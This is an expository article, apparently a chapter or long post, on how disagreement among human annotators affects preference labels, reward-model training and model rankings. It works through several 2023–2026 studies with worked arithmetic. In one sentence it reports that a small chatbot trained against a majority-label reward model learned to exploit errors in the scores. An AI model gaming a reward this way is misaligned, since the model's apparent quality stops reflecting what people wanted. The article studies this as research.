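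The same difficulty affects agreement between different people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, and pairwise agreement was 71.4%. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for their model, which reached 65.68%, and attribute most of its remaining errors to "genuinely ambiguous samples". But a model could exceed that ceiling. If each expert had an 83% chance of preferring the same report in every pair, agreement would be about the same, and a model that always chose that report would match an individual expert 83% of the time. One round of votes isn't enough to tell whether the pairs were ambiguous, the experts had different tastes, or some of them were careless.

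### Answers without an opinion behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine their votes. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Such people may answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

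The paper sorts annotators' answers into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no underlying opinion. A *constructed preference* is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. A *measurement artifact* results from a problem in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or a reply the annotator didn't read. A *genuine preference* expresses something the annotator values, though it may not be fully settled.

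Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later to detect non-attitudes, rewording it to detect constructed preferences, and changing the order of the replies to detect artifacts. Genuine preferences should stay stable over time and across wordings, fit the person's answers to related questions, and predict what the person does.

The researchers applied the first of these tests to PRISM, where participants had rated individual replies on a 100-point scale. Some had, by chance, rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the rating changed by at least 15 points. The average change was 35 points.

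| Type | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a user about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

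The 57% covers only cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the ratings had changed, so it isn't the share of all annotators' answers that are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the sample can't show how common each type is among consistent answers. In a broader comparison of 683 pairs where the same person had rated very similar content twice, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). That is closer to a measure of how often ratings shift, but it doesn't show why they shifted.

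The mix of types also depends on which exchanges recur word for word. Greetings and thanks are likely to, and 18 of the 44 cases were such social formulas. The researchers classed all 18 as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about such an exchange. The other seven non-attitudes were answers to factual questions. One person gave ratings of 89 and later 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

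All 44 cases had failed the same test, so the researchers sorted them into types by judging the content. This is reasonable for the greeting, but less so for the geocache answer, because the person might have read it carefully one time and carelessly the other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings as a non-attitude.

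A shifting rating is also weaker evidence of instability than a reversed choice. Someone who rates two replies 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Friday has lowered both by 20 points but still prefers the same one. The person may have become stricter or may have just read some better replies. Comparisons remove that kind of drift, so the PRISM cases can't be used to estimate how often people would reverse a choice between two replies.

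#### Different words for the same request

For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, not chatbot replies, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. In 281 cases, the same person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases and were within 15 points of each other in 70.8%.

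In the most extreme case, one person rated two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Of all annotators, 24.2% rated these two prompts more than 30 points apart, compared with 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software and 5.0% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so people as a group found one wording more harmful. The researchers believe the wording influenced them, but the prompts may not have been equivalent. One asked how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Some readers may have taken the second for an engineering question. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The software pair had almost the same averages (48.2 and 49.3), so the large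 individual differences there don't suggest that people in general found one wording more harmful.

The test also has no baseline, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. It is therefore unknown how many ratings would have moved by more than 30 points with the wording unchanged. If 15% would have moved anyway, the change of wording would explain little of the 16.7%.

The ratings also appear to contain stable personal differences. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than those based on the consensus. That would be hard to achieve if the ratings were mostly noise, though some of the gain could come from learning that certain people rate everything higher.

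#### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent half of the annotators reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half made more prompts count as harmful.

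The researchers measured inconsistency by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. This is different from checking whether someone changes their answer to the same item. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts about privacy from serious ones will vary more within that theme than someone who rates them all 90. The filter may therefore remove people who make fine distinctions, along with those who answer erratically.

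Prompts with average ratings near 50 can change sides whenever the panel changes, so it is also hard to say how many reversals are due to consistency without a comparison that removes the same number of annotators at random. The appendix reports 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result, but it doesn't establish that the new labels are more accurate.

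The paper also argues that inattention alone doesn't explain these problems. Annotators who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent answers, and the inconsistencies varied with the content and wording. Personal characteristics, such as age or education, explained almost none of the differences in consistency. These findings are evidence against blaming a few bad annotators, but someone who passes an attention check can still lose concentration on another item.

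Consistency tests don't detect when annotators interpret the criterion differently, because each annotator can apply their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Finding out which meaning an annotator used requires other methods, such as interviews.

### Asking annotators to explain their choices

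Annotators' explanations may not separate differences in taste from mistakes, because people can defend choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowd workers choose between pairs of replies and then explain their choices. For four comparisons per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

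In one case, a worker chose a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu takes the result as evidence that annotators construct their preferences while answering. The result is consistent with that view, but failing to notice a swap mainly shows that people didn't remember, or didn't object to, the text in front of them. They no longer saw the two replies side by side, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Those who missed a swap might have made the same choice again if they had seen both replies.

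Explanations are more informative when people check them later. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. They then judged whether the explanations supported the labels. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own explanations, and to 0.69 after they reviewed one another's.

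A label that the annotator later rejects was probably a mistake, while one that the annotator still finds justified is a better candidate for a real difference in interpretation. The further rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because colleagues can reject unusual readings as well as errors. There may also be little to check when an annotator prefers a short answer about a necklace to a long one, because "I like short answers" justifies the vote whether or not anyone else shares that taste.

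### Looking for patterns across many items

Even without repeats, developers can learn something from votes if they know who cast them. A person who chose the shorter reply on 45 of 50 items was almost certainly not choosing at random, although this alone doesn't show whether they like brevity or were saving effort. Statistical methods use such patterns, but their results depend on their assumptions about disagreement.

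The Dawid-Skene method weights votes by estimates of each annotator's reliability. It assumes that every item has one true label, that each annotator has a fixed tendency to make errors, and that annotators err independently of one another among items with the same true label. A simple version starts with the majority labels, counts how often each annotator departs from them, and uses those counts to reweight the votes and recalculate the labels. It then repeats the counting and reweighting until the results settle.

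Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with A and B equally likely beforehand. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B. The odds that A is correct are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being the true label even though B has the majority, which is sensible for a factual question.

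When annotators differ in taste, the method can count a sincere vote as evidence for the opposite label, which is worse than giving it too little weight. Suppose most of the pool likes short replies, and one careful annotator who likes detail votes against the majority on 90% of items. The method will estimate that this person is wrong 90% of the time and count their vote for A as nine-to-one evidence that the true label is B. Nothing in the votes distinguishes this person from someone who misread the instructions and reversed the scale.

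*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* used a cruder version of the same reasoning to exclude its sixth annotator, whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the five. The lower agreement could reflect either carelessness or unusual taste.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a model that doesn't need a single true label. It attributes variation in labels to item difficulty, individual annotators' tendencies and alignment between particular annotators. In the paper's case study, item difficulty was not the dominant source of disagreement. Annotators had stable tendencies, and some pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. Random errors wouldn't produce such patterns, but a shared misreading of the instructions could.

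### Measuring polarization

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, look for opposing camps in people's ratings by charting how many people gave each score. If opinions cluster around one value, the chart has a single peak and polarization is 0. If the chart has two peaks, polarization is the largest increase in bar height from one score to the next, moving away from the highest bar, divided by the height of that bar.

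Suppose 20 people rate a reply from 1 to 5, with 8, 2, 0, 2 and 8 people choosing each score in turn. Starting from the peak at 1, the largest rise from one score to the next is from two people at 4 to eight at 5. Polarization is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. If ten people had chosen 1 and ten had chosen 5, polarization would be 1.

The researchers then check whether the camps match known groups. In a simulated example, polarization is 0.62 among all annotators but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, which suggests that much of the disagreement is between women and men. To guard against coincidence, they compare the polarization within a group with the polarization in random groups of the same size, averaged over a dataset.

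They applied it to four datasets of ratings for toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety, and found statistically significant links with race and gender, though some were very weak. In one safety dataset, the values for men and women were 0.028 and −0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the two datasets with only about five or six annotators per comment, grouping couldn't explain all the polarization, because some comments were still polarized within every possible group of three or more. In the two safety datasets from a project called DICES, which had roughly 70 to 120 annotators per item, the researchers could always find a group that wasn't polarized. This test is lenient, since any three people who happen to give the same rating count as a group. With 70 annotators and a handful of possible answers, three such people always exist, so finding them is no evidence of a real social or cultural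 divide.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also estimated polarization from random samples of different numbers of annotators to see how much the estimates varied. The estimates became steadier with more annotators, but improved little beyond about 20 per item. Only DICES had enough annotators to test this, so the figure may not apply to other material. They also intend their method for whole datasets, and it doesn't identify which items divide the groups.

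Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to measuring polarization. A choice between A and B always gives a polarization of 0, because a histogram with only two bars can't have separate peaks. The five-point scale in MultiPref avoids that problem, but four votes per item are too few. If one person chose each answer except the tie, polarization would be 1, the same as if half the annotators strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B.

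## What happens when contested labels train a reward model?

Developers can train a reward model on each item's majority label, on every individual vote, or only on the items where annotators agreed. This choice affects how far apart the model learns to score two replies and whether those scores reflect any of the disagreement.

### Learning from a 3–2 vote

In the Bradley-Terry model, if d is reply A's score minus reply B's, the probability that a person prefers A is P = 1 / (1 + e^−d). Training adjusts the scores to minimize a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each vote. If a share s of an item's votes went to A, the average loss per vote is:

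loss = −s × ln P − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)

As the gap grows, this loss changes at a rate of P − s. It falls while the predicted probability P is below the vote share s and rises once P is above s, so it is lowest when the two are equal. That happens at a gap of ln(s / (1 − s)), which is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, for a 3–2 vote and about 1.39 for a 4–1 vote.

A majority label sets the target s to 1 for both items. The predicted probability P never quite reaches 1, so the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows.

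| Gap between A and B | Predicted chance of A | Loss, all votes of a 3–2 item | Loss, all votes of a 4–1 item | Loss, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The formula doesn't account for ties. A developer can leave them out or count each as half a vote for each side. For the necklace item (A, A, B, tie), the best gap is 0.69 with the tie left out and 0.51 with it split.

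In practice the gap stays finite, partly because developers stop training early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single pass through the data because reward models overfit quickly. Conflicting labels on similar items also limit the gap. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of items that look alike to the model, and 60% of the annotator pool prefers A on each. The majority of five votes will be A on 68% of the items, so the model learns a gap of 0.77 instead of the 0.41 that matches the pool's preference. If 80% of the pool prefers A, it learns 2.79 instead of 1.39. Majority labels therefore exaggerate the pool's preference even when the model averages over many items. Using a single random vote per item avoids this, because in the first example 60% of those votes would go to A.

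Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high scores but penalize it for drifting from its original behaviour. If it originally gave A and B equally often, the best solution under this objective gives A with odds of e^(d/β) to 1, where d is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of 0.41 and β = 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators' votes. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. Training on all votes makes the reward model's probabilities more accurate, but a weak penalty can still amplify the majority view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls this preference collapse.

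### Majority labels compared with all votes

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models of both kinds from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new items from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley-Terry models assigned to the reply they scored higher, so the minimum is 0.5.

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
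|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on all votes made the models less confident, as the formula predicts. But whichever labels they were trained on, the models were about as decisive on items with diverging preferences as on items with high agreement. An item had diverging preferences if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight.

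Some of that decisiveness may be justified, because diverging items include some 3–1 votes, for which the best reward gap is 1.10, or a 75% probability that the majority's choice is preferred. The models also had to predict the split on a new item from its text alone.

Another kind of model, trained on HelpSteer2's majority labels, predicted each reply's helpfulness score directly. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points on high-agreement items, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging items. The sharpest conflicts, where each reply had at least one strong supporter, had an average gap of 1.34, slightly larger than for diverging items overall.

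Larger models' predictions were no less confident. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading open reward model at the time, gave the reply it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref's high-agreement items and 0.76 on items that most annotators had called ties.

### A near-tie and two opposed camps

Annotators may split evenly between two replies because they find them equally good and choose at random, or because half of them firmly prefer each reply. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the labels best by giving the two replies the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish indifference from disagreement. A model that predicts the average rating doesn't distinguish them either, because a reply that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5.

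Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well reward models could detect diverging items. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging item as more contested than a randomly chosen item from the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5. For models that give each reply a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of divergence.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
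|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread, from winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, from ties and strengths too | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Classifier over ratings | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The single-score models did no better than guessing. This may be because the helpfulness model's average gap for diverging items fell between its averages for ties and clear preferences. A rule that flags small gaps will tend to catch ties first, and one that flags large gaps will tend to catch the clearest items first.

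### Predicting the spread of opinion

The next two models in the table predict an average score for each reply and a spread, which represents how much annotators' opinions of the reply vary. The difference between two replies' scores then follows a bell curve instead of taking a single value.

The spread is hard to learn if the developer records only which reply won. When the two averages are equal, the predicted chance of A is 50% whatever the spread. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used ties and the strength of each preference. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. With equal averages, the predicted votes now depend on the spread:

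| Spread (standard deviation) of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The narrow curve represents a near-tie and the wide one a conflict, although a single bell curve can't have the two separate peaks that opposed groups of annotators would produce. On MultiPref, this method raised AUROC from 0.46 to 0.62 and was no less accurate than an ordinary model trained on majority labels. An earlier version, which used only the winner of each comparison, reached an AUROC of 0.55 and was barely better than chance at predicting which reply people preferred. The two versions also differ in how they treat similar replies, so the extra information in the votes may not explain the whole improvement.

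For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5. They treated a high predicted share of 1s and 5s as a sign of conflict. This classifier was the best at detecting items on which annotators diverged, with an AUROC of 0.65, but it was slightly less accurate than most of the other models at predicting preferences.

An AUROC of 0.62 is still low. If the detector's values for diverging and other items follow bell curves of equal width, catching a third of the diverging items means also flagging about a fifth of the others. In a set where 36 of 100 items diverge, the detector would flag 12 items correctly and 13 wrongly. At an AUROC of 0.65, it would flag about 14 correctly with the same number of false alarms. Detectors this weak could help a team decide which items to collect more votes on, but would be a poor basis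 for removing items automatically.

#### Distributions with more than one peak

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to represent opposed camps directly. Their model turns random noise into a score through a series of small corrections that depend on the prompt and the reply. Repeating this 32 times with new noise gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several. They trained their main version on about 569,000 examples with scores for up to 19 qualities.

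On HelpSteer2, which includes individual human ratings, the reward model produced separate clusters of scores 37.6% of the time when the ratings of a reply's helpfulness were at most one point apart. The rate rose to 55.5% when ratings were at least two points apart, and to 63.2% when a reply had received both low and high ratings.

The trend is in the right direction, but there are again many false alarms. About 43% of replies had human ratings at least two points apart. Based on these figures, a reply whose model scores form separate clusters has about a 53% chance of being one of them. The human benchmark is also rough, because most replies had only three ratings, and ratings of 2, 2 and 4 already form two separate clusters.

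The model averaged 66.2% across a set of public tests, compared with 62.3% for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Wang, He and colleagues attribute this gain to the new scoring method. But they built their model on the text-processing part of another reward model, FsfairX, which averaged 64.3% using its original single score. The gain over FsfairX is only 1.9 points.

They also let the model abstain on the 30% of comparisons where its distributions overlapped most. In one test of helpfulness, accuracy on the remaining comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. Some improvement is expected whenever a model skips the comparisons it is least sure of. An ordinary reward model could do the same by skipping pairs with a small gap in scores, and the experiment doesn't compare the two methods.

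#### Fixing the scale with extra labels

A model that learns an average and a spread only from which reply won also can't determine how large the spread is, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all its predictions unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and propose fixing it with labels that record whether each reply clears a low and a high bar for quality.

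A reply's chances of exceeding two thresholds determine both its average and its spread. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a reply that has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 16% chance of exceeding the higher one must have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0 but the spread is about 4.

A Llama-3.2-3B reward model trained on MultiPref without the extra labels scored 73.2% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Versions trained with the labels scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. When the training data was HelpSteer3, the model scored 78.7% without the labels and between 79.9% and 83.8% with them.

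The extra labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from LLM judges, not from human annotators, and the baselines had no access to them. The improvement could therefore come from copying a stronger model's judgments, whether or not the spread is correct. Because the labels came from models, it is also unclear whether the spread measures human disagreement.

### Training on vote shares

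A simpler option is to keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and train it on the share of votes for each reply. Fang and colleagues used the same model and datasets for their vote-share and majority-label baselines, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows results on two public tests, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

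| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

With both MultiPref and HelpSteer3, training on vote shares gave better probabilities on PPE-P than training on majority labels, which fits the arithmetic of the 3–2 vote. Three of the four models still did worse on that measure than always answering 50% would, because they were too confident when wrong. On RewardBench, majority labels gave accuracy 4.2 points higher with MultiPref but 1.7 points lower with HelpSteer3.

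The researchers also used the two models to train a small chatbot, with different results. With the model trained on majority labels, the quality of the chatbot's replies soon declined as it learned to exploit errors in the scores. Quality did not decline as quickly with the model trained on vote shares. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, so the result is not evidence that people would have noticed the difference.

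*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses vote shares to train a group of reward models. The weighted share of models that prefer a reply is meant to match the share of annotators who do. If annotators split 3–2 for reply A over reply B, models with 60% of the total weight should favour A and the rest should favour B. The researchers trained the models one at a time, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. A developer could then train a separate chatbot with each reward model, so that minority preferences would shape some of the replies.

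The baseline was the best possible single model that picks a winner for each item. When annotators split 3–2 in favor of response A, such a model predicts 100% for A when the true share is 60%, for a squared error of 0.16. Groups of only two to four reward models had a lower average error than this baseline on all four datasets. Three of the datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, used human votes. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, scoring models stood in for ten annotators, so the disagreement was simulated.

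This is an easy baseline to beat. A single Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.41 also predicts 60% for the 3–2 item, but the comparison ignores this. The experiment shows that a group of models can reproduce vote shares better than a model that only picks winners, but not that a group predicts them better than one well-trained model. The groups also don't reveal the real camps among annotators, since many different mixtures of opinion can produce the same vote shares.

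#### Keeping every rating

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 chatbot replies to gender-related prompts, and about three people rated each reply. The researchers trained seven models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model from preference data without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the models' new replies were.

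| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. But aggregation also left less than a third as many labels to train on, since the 5,475 individual toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 replies. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, which would leave only about 260 with full agreement. That small amount of data might be enough to explain the weak result in the last row.

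Averages and majority ratings are easier to compare, since both give one label per reply. Averaging worked much better than taking the majority rating, and nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average retains some information about dissent, because ratings of 1, 1 and 4 become a 2 instead of a 1, but it doesn't preserve the separate views. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using dissenting ratings than for keeping them separate.

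### Dropping the contested items

Developers can also remove items with contested labels. NVIDIA excluded the HelpSteer2 items with the most disagreement from its public release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a stricter recipe that collects three votes per pair of replies and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A 2–1 split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs remain.

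Keeping only the labels on which all three annotators agree makes the data more reliable, but it also makes opinion look more uniform than it is. If 80% of the pool prefers reply A to reply B, all three annotators choose A on 51.2% of items and B on 0.8%. The minority's share falls from 20% of all votes to 1.5% of the remaining labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those labels learns a reward gap of 4.16 between the replies, three times the 1.39 it would learn from all the votes. The gap triples whatever the split in the pool, because requiring three matching votes cubes the odds of A over B, and the gap is the logarithm of those odds.

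In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (AAAI 2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues provide evidence for filtering. They argue that training data should contain consistently strong preferences rather than preferences of widely varying strength. An ordinary label treats a preference as certain, so if only a share p of people would choose the winning reply, the error in the loss is proportional to (1 − p)². The average error over a dataset is smallest when p is high and varies little.

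The argument shows that majority-style labels suit items on which nearly everyone agrees. Contested items could still be useful, because replacing the majority-style label with a 60% vote share would remove the error for an item with p = 0.6. The researchers reject this option as too expensive. They calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 votes per item when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required.

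Instead, they trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's dataset, ranked the items by the gap between the model's scores for the two replies, and kept those with the largest gaps. After training chatbots on this subset, they had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' replies with the replies annotators had originally preferred.

| Chatbot | Win rate, full data | Best win rate, random subset | Best win rate, largest gaps |
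|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The filter beat both alternatives for all three chatbots, usually with 40% to 60% of the data. The subset figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from several sizes the researchers tried. A random subset of the Mistral data even beat the full set by 4.5 points. Performance declined when the filter removed too much data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

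This experiment included no disagreement between people. The researchers checked whether a large gap indicates agreement by asking GPT-4 to judge 512 items 12 times each. It gave the same answer every time on more than half of the items in the top fifth by gap, and on fewer than 40% in the bottom fifth. Repeated answers from one model measure its consistency, and people with different tastes could still disagree about those items. GPT-4 also agreed with the original labels much more often in the top fifth, so the filter may have favoured preferences that GPT-4 shares. The final chatbots were then judged by GPT-4 as well.

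#### An older test with human votes

The best direct test of agreement levels in these studies used summaries of Reddit posts, not chatbot replies. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) drew on comparisons with several human votes each. On one pair, 22 annotators all chose the same summary, and on another they split 11–11. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered a balanced range, and one was a random sample.

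The training set with a balanced range of agreement produced the most accurate model on 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate by a clear margin. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that near-unanimous comparisons often have an obvious winner, so a model learns only superficial differences from them, while a range of agreement gives it both easy and hard examples.

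A random test set also contains a range of agreement, which may favour models trained on a similar mix. In a further comparison, the researchers checked the models' scores against experts' ratings of news summaries. The balanced model's scores correlated better with ratings of coherence (0.54 against 0.35 for the high-agreement model) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51). The high-agreement model's scores correlated better with ratings of factual consistency with the source (0.75 against 0.35). Filtering for agreement may therefore change which qualities a reward model learns, as well as how accurate it is.

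These results contradict those of Lin and colleagues less than they seem to. Training only on the most contested items worked badly in the summary experiment, and removing the items with the smallest score gaps helped in the other, but neither result supports keeping only unanimous items. The studies also removed different kinds of items, because a small gap between two scores is not the same as a divided human vote.

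### Weighting votes by reliability

A developer can keep every item but give some annotators less influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and updates the estimate repeatedly during training, much like the Dawid-Skene method. It compared this approach with ordinary DPO on MultiPref, using real disagreement among 227 annotators. An LLM judge then compared the trained chatbots with a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, whose main score adjusts for reply length. The score rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

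These are useful gains over a baseline trained on the same data, and they suggest that some MultiPref votes are less useful for training than others. The annotators with low weights weren't necessarily careless, because unusual taste can also lower an annotator's estimated reliability. If the LLM judge's ratings match the majority's taste, reducing the influence of annotators with unusual taste will raise the chatbot's score even though their votes were sincere.

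## Do split votes change which model wins?

Developers who compare models usually look at the overall win rate, not at single items. Two groups of annotators can disagree about many items and still produce the same win rate.

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 1,000 prompts, and one group of annotators prefers X on 540 and Y on 460. A second group picks the opposite winner on 200 of the prompts. If 100 results change in each direction, X still wins 540. If 130 change from X to Y and only 70 from Y to X, X wins 480 and Y wins 520. The groups disagree on 20% of the prompts in both cases, but the change in win rate depends on how unevenly the changed results are divided between the two models.

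Random labeling errors mostly cancel out. If X should win 540 of 1,000 comparisons with Y but one label in five is wrong at random, X loses 108 of its wins and gains 92 from Y, which leaves it with 524. X is still ahead, but two equally good models would differ by at least 48 wins by chance about one time in seven.

Errors that mostly favour one model don't cancel out. If annotators prefer long replies and model X writes longer ones, most of the errors help X. Adding prompts then makes the estimated win rate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

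Counting the majority label on each prompt can produce a different winner from counting every vote. Suppose three people judge each of 100 prompts. Model X wins 55 of them by 2–1, and model Y wins 45 by 3–0. X has the majority on 55% of the prompts but only 110 of the 300 votes (37%). Real models are unlikely to differ this much in their winning margins, but when two models are close, a small difference in margins is enough to change the winner.

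### Two pools, one ranking

Two crowd workers and two experts judged every item in MultiPref, so the dataset can be used to check how much disagreement cancels out in practice. Jha ranked its six models once with the crowd workers' labels and once with the experts', and the two rankings were identical. Yet the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items, and on another 14.4% only one group called a tie.

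The result was similar on MT-Bench, where Jha compared labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from experts they had recruited. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. This comparison covered a different set of six models, and again none changed rank.

Jha also found that the MultiPref pools disagreed about as often when the two models were close in quality (48.1% for the closest third of comparisons) as when they were far apart (51.4% for the most uneven third). This is evidence against the idea that people disagree mainly when models are close. Both rates are much higher than the 23.6% figure, presumably because they include items on which a pool was split.

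The 9.2% could come entirely from chance differences between pairs of people rather than from a difference between experts and crowd workers. Suppose all four annotators came from a single pool in which, on each item, 80% of people prefer the same reply. When two pairs from that pool each agree internally, they will still choose opposite replies 11% of the time. Jha had no second pair of experts or crowd workers to compare with and so couldn't rule this out.

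### How the tie-breaking rule changes the count

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. A pool of two people has no majority when they disagree, so about half of the experts' labels depend on a tie-breaking rule. Jha tried several rules. Under "A, then B, then tie", for example, a split pool is given whichever of its two answers comes first in that list.

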